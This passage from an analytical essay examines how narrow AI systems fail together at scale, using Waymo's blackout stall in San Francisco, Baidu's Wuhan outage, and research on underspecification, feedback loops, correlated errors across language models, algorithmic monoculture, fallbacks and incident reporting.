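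Carroll's staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold, The Voice of San Francisco reported. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood said the law requires an answer within 30 seconds. Waymo told the supervisors that the surge in requests from cars had also slowed its answers on the hotline. So the city had trouble reporting blocked roads when the most cars were blocking them.

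Officials had to press Waymo for the figures. According to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), the company's representative at a state conference on 9 January declined to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets. Three weeks later, Waymo volunteered the number of stops in a filing to the commission. In the same filing, it said the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue for the new rules under discussion and opposed any required response time for customer support.

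Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff. His office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), states that no federal standards cover the work and that all seven companies refused to say how often their staff step in. Without that figure, regulators cannot work out how large an emergency a company's staff could handle. The report also describes a Waymo that illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information. Rushing staff through a backlog could therefore cause a different kind of accident.

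### What Waymo changed

Waymo added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so that it can act sooner. It can also mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more information and reduces the number of requests. In the invented example, if 800 cars each sent a request once an hour instead of every 20 minutes, the staff would receive 800 requests an hour, well within their capacity.

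This is cheaper than hiring enough people for the worst day, because a staff able to answer 2,400 requests an hour would be busy only a sixth of the time on a normal day. But the blackout marker removes only requests about dark signals, and cars that check less often may make more mistakes. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, accepts that risk. He told the Chronicle that the cars could have avoided the jams if they had been allowed to proceed without the extra check.

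During the blackout on 20 December, police directed traffic by hand at some intersections. Eleven months later, Waymo recalled its cars for a software update, partly because they had trouble at such intersections, according to Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*.

### Other stoppages in 2026

On 31 March 2026, many robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan. A traffic police officer put the number at 100 or more, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. Baidu had more than 1,000 driverless cars in the city, so roughly a tenth of them stopped. Police reported no injuries. According to a later article on the Chinese news site ifeng, there were several rear-end collisions, and one passenger was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours.

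The police said only that there had been a "system failure". The ifeng article says the cars lost contact with Baidu's central computers, which triggered a risk-reduction rule that made them stop where they were. If so, Wuhan had the problem that experts at first suspected in San Francisco, a lost connection, and the cars' safety rule made them block the road.

San Vicente (2026) reported in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* that China stopped authorising robotaxis for several months, then resumed in July. A draft national standard completed in June would require a car to cope using its own systems when communication is unstable or remote help fails. This requirement would loosen the coupling between cars more than extra staff would, because a car that can reach the kerb by itself can wait there for 20 minutes without blocking anyone.

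Waymo has had smaller stoppages since the blackout. About a dozen of its cars got stuck in traffic after San Francisco's fireworks on 4 July 2026, and some ran out of battery, according to SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026). On 18 November several cars stalled during heavy rain and flooding, and Waymo suspended its Bay Area service at about 11 a.m. The following Monday it suspended service at 4 a.m., before the next storms arrived, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). Suspending service early is a sensible precaution for bad weather, but it isn't possible for a substation fire or an earthquake, which nobody can forecast.

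### Whether Waymo should have expected it

In Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, said, "This is not an edge case. California loses power all the time." Koopman called the failure "entirely foreseeable". Waymo called the combination of circumstances a novel challenge, and its cars had indeed coped with smaller outages.

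The critics have the stronger argument, because some of them had described the danger quite precisely. Smith and another law professor, Matthew Wansley, had called for emergency plans that accounted for overwhelmed remote assistants and retrieval crews, and for roads blocked by driverless cars. In October 2025 a paper that Wansley co-wrote urged regulators to require companies to take part in simulated emergencies. By the standard applied to Challenger and the 737 MAX, these warnings were specific enough to act on, though it is not known whether anyone in charge at Waymo had read them. Waymo also knew the size of its fleet and staff, and had data on how often its cars requested help in smaller outages.

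Koopman and Cummings both want robotaxi companies to meet extra permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size. Koopman worries more about an earthquake. He described the blackout as "just a shot across the bow" in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). An earthquake could block roads and cut phone links across the whole city while many more people needed ambulances. Retrieval crews might be unable to reach the cars. Nobody has tested a fleet in such conditions, so we can only guess how large the danger is, but it should be taken seriously because the city's dispatchers and Waymo's staff spent hours dealing with a power cut.

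### Why the crash record does not answer the question

Waymo defends its cars largely by citing their safety record in ordinary driving. At the March hearing it said that its cars in San Francisco had 88 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers. The Los Angeles Times analysed federal data and found that the vast majority of incidents involving Waymos injured no one. Waymo also argues that the dark traffic lights were a main cause of the gridlock, which is plausible, since human drivers were stuck too. If the 88 per cent figure is right, the cars may prevent far more harm in a year than an evening like 20 December causes.

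But a crash rate is the number of crashes divided by miles driven, and a car stopped at an intersection adds little to either. The whole fleet could stop for an evening and delay an ambulance by 40 minutes, and the rate would hardly change.

The rate is also an average, so it doesn't show whether cars fail separately or together. In a fleet of 1,000 cars that are each stuck for nine hours a year, about one car is stuck at any given moment if the failures are unrelated, and a tow truck can deal with it. If all the cars get stuck on the same evening, they can block a city, even though the average is the same.

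More miles of ordinary driving provide little evidence about simultaneous failures. Waymo had driven over 100 million miles without a driver by the time of the blackout, but a citywide emergency counts as roughly one trial, however many cars are in it, and the company had been through very few. It would be more useful to measure how many cars can stop at once and how long they block the road. When the supervisors asked how long the disabled cars had obstructed traffic on 20 December, Waymo's representatives declined to tell them.

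## What the record implies for narrow AI systems used at scale

Waymo's trouble in San Francisco arose because hundreds of cars shared one remote staff. Several researchers had already used Perrow's theory of normal accidents to warn that AI systems would tend to fail because of how their parts interact. Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, argued that even narrow AI systems are often complex and tightly coupled enough to make such accidents inevitable. He thought many of them might be more prone to these accidents than nuclear plants or aircraft.

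*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) turned the theory into a way to rate a system before it fails. *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2023) described a normal accident as "only a matter of time" and added that AI is easier to obtain than a reactor and usually works only up to a certain level of accuracy.

### Opacity, speed, coupling and competition

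The argument depends on claims about how opaque, fast and tightly coupled AI systems are, and about the pressure on the companies that run them.

The claim that these systems are opaque is the easiest to accept. Older translation programs worked in steps, and engineers could check the output of each one. Bianchi and colleagues point out that a newer program does the whole job in a single neural network, which has no such checkpoints. But Perrow's interactive complexity depends on connections between parts, and an opaque part may have few. A model that reads scans and prints a suggestion for a doctor is very opaque but controls nothing. Its opacity hides its limit of validity, a problem closer to Petroski's concerns than to Perrow's. Opacity can also hide near misses, since Maas notes that people may not know what a near miss would look like.

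Tools that explain a model's output may help, but Williams and Yampolskiy warn that a misleading explanation can be worse than a bare report that something is wrong. The valve light at Three Mile Island did harm by misleading the operators in this way.

Automated systems can act quickly with or without AI. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, mentions the trading firm Knight Capital, whose system lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly. But speed is dangerous only when an output takes effect before anyone can check it. Maas accepts that a biased program for advising judges on sentences is a serious problem but is less likely to set off a cascade, because a court acts slowly enough for someone to notice errors.

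Coupling is the weakest premise, at least as a claim about AI in general. Bianchi and colleagues conceded in 2023 that AI models were not yet tightly coupled, because few systems fed one model's output into another. They expected this to change, and it has in products that depend on another company's model. But coupling depends on how people connect a system, so it varies from one use to the next. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) deals with far more speculative dangers, but it sensibly requires anyone who applies Perrow to an AI system to describe the actual interactions.

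Most of Bianchi and colleagues' examples would not meet that requirement. An automated system in India denied food rations to someone who later starved. A translation program turned "good morning" into "attack them", and police arrested an innocent man. The harms were grave, but each apparently began with one wrong output that people acted on. Bianchi and colleagues also say that Chernobyl unfolded much as Perrow had outlined, although Perrow did not count it as a normal accident.

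Competitive pressure affects other industries as well as AI, and Boeing's hurry with the 737 MAX supports Kroll and colleagues' account of disasters at least as well as it supports Perrow's. Maas hoped that a shared interest in safety would lead companies in transport and healthcare to share what they learned, but he also feared that they would keep incidents quiet to avoid revealing how their systems work. Waymo's response was closer to what he feared when it refused to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrecy.

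Williams and Yampolskiy rate AI systems on how long an output takes to have an effect, how well people can see the state of the system, how closely they watch it and how easily they can correct it. These ratings are more useful than a verdict on AI as a whole because they differ widely among systems that all count as narrow AI.

| System | Delay before the output takes effect | Can people see that something is wrong? | Can they correct it in time? |
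|---|---|---|---|
| Trading programs in the Flash Crash | Thousandths of a second | Poorly, because the visible orders looked normal | No, only an automatic pause was fast enough |
| Cloudflare's older bot-scoring software | Almost none | Poorly, because a false zero looks like a real score | Only after finding the bad file |
| A model that suggests diagnoses to a doctor | Minutes to days | Yes, by looking at the scan | Yes, by overruling the model |

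The situation in the last row can get worse even if the model does not change. Williams and Yampolskiy note that as a system becomes more automated, people pay less attention and lose the skill they would need to take over.

### When one input changes, the model uses the others differently

Learned models also have peculiarities of their own. Sculley and colleagues summed up one as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A model combines its inputs, so engineers cannot consider the effect of any input separately from the rest.

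Suppose a model estimates the temperature of a cold store from two thermometers, A and B, and B always reads 2 degrees too high. From past data, the model learns to average the two readings and subtract 1 degree, which gives the right answer. Then a technician corrects B. Both thermometers are now accurate, but the model still subtracts 1 degree, so its estimate is 1 degree too low.

Retraining the model would solve this, but it can introduce a different risk. Suppose A and B used to have random errors of the same size, and the technician replaces B with a thermometer whose errors are half as large. The best estimate now gives B four-fifths of the weight instead of half, so the model relies much less on A, even though A has not changed. If B later develops a fault and reads 10 degrees too high, the estimate will be wrong by 8 degrees. Before the retraining, it would have been wrong by 5.

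Sculley and colleagues also describe undeclared consumers, which are programs that use a model's output without its owners' knowledge. An engineer who improves the model may disrupt a program they have never heard of. This is a good example of interactive complexity, and it can arise simply because someone under deadline pressure used the most convenient data.

The 2015 paper drew on the engineers' experience and did not measure how often such things happen. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues provide some newer evidence in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025). They trained 1,500 models to classify medical images, and in one experiment they replaced a network with a version that had nearly four times as many adjustable numbers. Average accuracy on chest X-rays only went from 83.0 to 82.8 per cent, but repeated copies of the model agreed with each other more or less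 than before on about 13 per cent of the cases. A hospital that checked only average accuracy would miss this change.

### Models with the same score can behave differently

Engineers usually start training a network from random numbers, which depend on a number called the seed. Different seeds give different models, even with the same data and method. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process **underspecified** if it can produce many models that do equally well on the usual test, which normally uses examples from the same source as the training data.

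Researchers trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed. On ordinary photographs, the copies averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

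They also tested ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease. The copies performed similarly on pictures from the four types of camera in the training data, but varied more on a fifth type. This variation matters in practice because clinics use many kinds of camera. The usual test could not reveal these differences between the copies, just as a test on 4-metre beams would not have shown the firm with the hoists what would happen with 12-metre beams.

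If misleading training data had been the only problem, all the copies should have failed in the same way. Instead they disagreed, and such disagreement can show engineers that a model is near its limit. Pairs of the image classifiers disagreed on 16 per cent of ordinary test photographs, but on 51 per cent of a set that other researchers had collected differently.

Lockfisch and colleagues found that disagreement between copies of a model matters even on familiar kinds of image. In their main experiments they compared 1,000 models in groups of 50, where the copies in each group differed only in the random starting values of the last layer. Statistical tests could distinguish only two of the models from the best in their group. Yet the share of cases in which the random starting values affected the diagnosis ranged from 1.2 per cent, in one group reading blood-cell images, to 50 per cent,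 in one reading breast ultrasound scans. The higher figure is rough because the ultrasound test had only 156 images.

Better models reduce the problem. On the ultrasound scans, the larger network raised average accuracy from 84.7 to 89.1 per cent, and the share of cases on which all the copies agreed rose by about 13 percentage points. The test did not address whether the larger network would also be steadier with an unfamiliar scanner. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) recommends training several models and comparing their outputs, because similar accuracy does not make them interchangeable.

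### When a model's outputs become its data

A model's decisions can affect the data it later learns from, whereas a bridge does not select the traffic that engineers later study. Suppose a bank lends to any group of customers whose estimated default rate is 10 per cent or less. One group's true default rate is 8 per cent, but 6 of its first 50 borrowers default. Chance alone would produce at least that many defaults about one time in five. The model estimates the group's rate at 12 per cent, so the bank stops lending to it and gets no new data that could correct the mistake.

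The opposite mistake tends to correct itself, because a group that looks safer than it is keeps getting loans, and those loans provide new evidence. Over time, most of the bank's remaining errors will be overly cautious ones, and its default figures will look excellent. Sculley and colleagues suggest some randomness as one remedy. The bank could lend to a few randomly chosen customers whom the model would refuse.

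Williams and Yampolskiy describe an older example, in which an automatic controller adjusts its own settings to suit the machine it runs. While the machine runs steadily, the data vary too little to keep the settings accurate, so the settings drift. Eventually the controller begins to swing back and forth. The swings produce more varied data, the controller readjusts, and the machine runs steadily again. Petroski blamed long success for making people careless, but this problem develops during steady operation without anyone being careless.

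Sculley and colleagues were more worried about hidden loops, in which separate systems affect each other through the outside world. They gave the example of two investment companies' models, each reacting to prices that the other has moved. A loop of this kind had already contributed to the Flash Crash.

Recent experiments have studied such loops with language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) simulates a freight market where these models act as shippers, and prices, capacities and ratings respond to their choices. On the first day the models made extremely similar choices. How long this lasted depended on the market's institutions, not on which models took part. The paper also cites a 2026 experiment by Ballestero and colleagues, in which language models kept making similar choices even when they would have earned more by differing, while human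 players in the same position varied their choices more.

These were general-purpose models, so the results apply most directly to narrow systems that companies build on them. If a hundred delivery planners all send their trucks down the same empty road, they will fill it. But the planners may spread out again if prices or reported delays change quickly enough, so the people who run a market or a road network have some control over the outcome without redesigning anyone's model.

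### The arithmetic of correlated failure

Suppose 1,000 sites each use a model that fails on 1 per cent of days. On average, 10 sites fail each day, whether or not their failures are related. But whether they are related affects how far the number of failures on a single day can stray from that average.

If the sites fail independently, between 4 and 16 will fail on about 96 per cent of days, and 30 or more will fail on less than one day in a million. If they all depend on one model that fails for everybody at once, none will fail on 99 days out of 100, and all 1,000 sites will fail on the other day.

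Most real cases fall in between. If *N* sites each fail with probability *p*, and ρ is the correlation between any two of them, the variance of the number of failures is

*Np*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*N* − 1)ρ].

The standard deviation is the square root of this.

| Correlation between sites | Average failures per day | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3.1 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10.4 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 31.6 |
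| 1 | 10 | 99.5 |

A correlation of 0.01 between sites has a negligible effect when there are only two, but among 1,000 sites it more than triples the standard deviation, because it applies to 499,500 pairs.

If each failure costs a fixed sum, the average total cost is the same in every row. Correlation matters when people can respond to only so many failures in a given time. A repair team that can handle 20 sites a day will almost always keep up with independent failures. If the sites share one model, the team will have nothing to do for months and then face so many failures at once that 980 sites go without help that day.

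The shared model also looks safer than it is. If failures were independent, the sites' owners would see about 300 in the first month. With the shared model, there is a 74 per cent chance that they would see none. A month without failures is the sort of success that encouraged the bridge designers to go further.

### How often different models make the same mistake

Using different models reduces risk only if they make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 language models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Buying the best model from each of two suppliers may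 therefore provide less variety than buying two less accurate models.

Newer tests have also found that models often make similar mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of three companies' models on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

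A standard formula shows how much correlated errors reduce the benefit of averaging forecasts. If *n* forecasters have errors of equal size with correlation ρ, their average forecast is as accurate as the average of *n* ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ] independent ones. Three models with an error correlation of 0.77 are therefore equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1.

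Some of this agreement may come from the test questions rather than from similarities between the models. A question often has one tempting wrong answer that people would choose too, so even independent models would agree more often than random guessing predicts. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that the amount of excess agreement depends on how one expects independent models to behave, and on which models and questions one includes. This is a good reason not to call models suspiciously alike, but it is less reassuring to an engineer who wants one model to catch another's errors, because that check fails when both choose the same wrong answer, whatever the reason.

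The effects on society are also in dispute. Economists and computer scientists call it **algorithmic monoculture** when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each company and still leave society worse off, because the companies' errors coincide. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. When each employer ranked the applicants with a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the roughly 0.3 per cent who would have got none if each employer had ranked them by lottery.

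A lottery is a strange ideal, though, because twenty employers with perfect judgement would all choose the same quarter of the applicants and reject the other 75 per cent. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that monoculture makes this kind of exclusion more likely, and warn against quick analogies with crop failure. (Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper.) *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds no grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring markets it models.

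These replies are about who gets a job and don't address the risk that a shared model stops working for everyone at once. Hedden and Raghavan accept that a variety of algorithms gives society more information, provided each is about as good as the single one they replace. That condition will often be hard to meet. If the shared model fails half as often as the alternatives, using it halves the average number of failures, but its users have to decide whether that is worth the occasional day when it fails for all of them.

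Different models may also depend on the same equipment. One Thursday morning in September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, from three competing companies, all had outages, while Google's Gemini was largely unaffected. Commentators blamed a shared cloud provider, a cyberattack or traffic connected with a new OpenAI model. The companies had confirmed no common cause at the time, so the outages don't prove a shared dependency. They were still a problem for any business that had counted on one of the three services as a backup for another. Even if only one had failed at first, its customers could have overloaded the others by switching to them.

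### Why AI may be easier to put right than a bridge

There is a good case that comparisons with bridges and reactors make AI look more dangerous than it is. Engineers can test a new model on recorded data before they release it, and they can log every output. Sharing a model also has an advantage, because one repair can reach every copy within minutes. Cloudflare ended its outage by restoring an older file, an option Moisseiff did not have with his bridge deck.

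All these advantages have limits. A recording contains only the conditions that someone recorded. The channel that delivers a correction to the whole fleet can also deliver a fault, as it did at Cloudflare. Going back to an earlier model works only if the things that model depends on have not changed. If the owners of the cold store retrained their model after the technician corrected thermometer B, then went back to the old version, the 1-degree error would return.

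Many harms from AI also come from familiar kinds of mistake. Kroll and colleagues discuss a model that American health services used to find patients who needed extra care. Its developers measured how ill patients were by the cost of their past care. Less money is spent on Black patients than on others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated how much care Black patients needed. The developers had been worried about bias but did not see that their measure concealed it.

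That was a bad design assumption, and engineers could have checked it by comparing the costs with direct measures of health. Explaining the case requires no new theory of accidents. The mistake resembles the assumption about aisles in a library more than the combination of faults at Three Mile Island.

Williams and Yampolskiy reviewed a public database of 92 AI incidents and found some malicious intent in only eight. The rest were mostly accidents, but this count cannot show how many involved an interaction or how many anyone had foreseen. The database is also far from a random sample, since it contains only failures that somebody noticed and reported.

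Even if most harms are ordinary, the usual tests may still miss them. Kroll and colleagues argue that a component needs good scores for accuracy, fairness or robustness, but that these scores do not show that the system around it is safe. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a Google DeepMind report, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) likewise find that most evaluations look at the model alone, and they call for more research on how people and models affect one another.

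### Applying STPA to machine learning

STPA, Leveson's method for finding unsafe commands and their causes, is one way to examine the whole system. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) draws seven lessons for AI from decades of work on the safety of automated systems. There is a strong case for applying these methods to AI, because a learned model can give a harmful output even when nothing has broken.

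The evidence is weaker, because the 2023 study of a version of STPA designed for machine learning supports using it to produce a fuller list of hazards but does not show that it reduces accidents in AI systems. The hazards that analysts find also depend largely on what they include in their diagram. If they had drawn one Waymo car and one remote assistant, they might have asked what would happen if an answer came late. They would have been more likely to think of a queue if they had drawn 800 cars and the whole staff.

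### Varied models and suppliers

Maas recommended varied AI designs so that one fault could not make them all fail. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, similarly advised building systems from several different models. Lockfisch and colleagues tested a similar approach by combining two, five or ten copies of a model. They accepted a diagnosis only when all the copies agreed and left the remaining cases for a doctor. The accepted diagnoses were more accurate, and with most kinds of image they depended less on the choice of copies.

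The method could not catch errors that all the copies shared. On some chest X-rays, every copy gave the same wrong diagnosis, so the system would have accepted it without asking a doctor. The copies differed only in their starting values, and separately designed models might do better. But in the Colombian law test, a majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 per cent of the questions.

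Weaker models in the group probably explain part of this result, and nobody can be sure in advance which model will do best on new questions. Even so, a majority vote of 15 independent models, each right 80 per cent of the time, would be correct on more than 99 per cent of questions. The vote fell well short of that because the models failed on the same questions.

Using different models together is therefore worthwhile only if someone has measured how much their errors differ, by counting how often one model is right when the other is wrong. This count has to be repeated as the models change. Sculley and colleagues warned that improving one model in a group can make the group worse if its remaining errors become more like the others', and Kim and colleagues' results suggest that errors tend to become more alike as models improve.

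### A planned fallback

A fallback is what a system does when its model is missing or gives an uncertain answer. It might use the last good version, apply a simple rule, stop, or refer the decision to a person. The trading pause in the Flash Crash was a simple fallback that worked, but in the Waymo blackout the fallback itself caused the trouble.

Bianchi and colleagues suggest loosening the coupling of an AI system in a car by asking the user to confirm an action. Waymo's remote checks were confirmations of this kind, and a hospital could have the same problem with them. Suppose it combines several models to read 1,000 scans a day and sends doctors the 5 per cent on which the models disagree. If a new scanner makes the models disagree on half the scans, the doctors will receive 500 a day instead of 50. It would be right to send those scans to doctors, but the hospital would have planned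 for a tenth of the work.

The person who takes over also needs time to think. At 15 public events, the face recognition system used by South Wales Police helped to catch 234 wanted people and raised 2,451 false alarms, so about 91 per cent of its alarms were wrong. Dietterich thinks an organisation could tolerate so many false alarms if staff checked every one, but an officer with a body camera, facing someone who may be armed, could not. The resulting advice is to keep AI out of situations where the people around it cannot work reliably, which is stricter than keeping a human involved.

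Maas adds that the human may be there mainly to take the blame. A company can test whether this is so by practising with the model switched off. If it plans to switch to a second supplier, it also has to check that the other model can do the same work and does not run on the same equipment.

### Reporting incidents

Aviation is the usual model for incident reporting. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and publishes its findings. *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars*, in Issues in Science and Technology, gives this as one reason flying has become so much safer. Better aircraft and training also helped, so the record does not show how much of the improvement came from the reports. The changes to inspections after the Aloha accident are a more specific example.

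Failure reports could be especially valuable for AI when many organisations share a model, since all of them can learn from one organisation's bad experience. But because companies often replace and retrain their models, a report that records only that a certain version failed may soon be useless. A report could stay useful for years, as Roebling's list of wrecked bridges did, if it explained which assumption was wrong.

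Voluntary reporting makes it easy for companies to keep embarrassing incidents to themselves. Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act therefore requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days. This requirement was set to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems by up to 16 months. The requirement has applied for at most a few months, which is too short a time to show whether it prevents accidents.

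The duty also covers only incidents that lead to serious harm, such as a death or lasting disruption to critical infrastructure. Such a limit spares the authorities a flood of reports like the one Perrow described at the nuclear regulator. But the same limit for reactors would have left out the stuck valve at Davis-Besse, because it hurt nobody.
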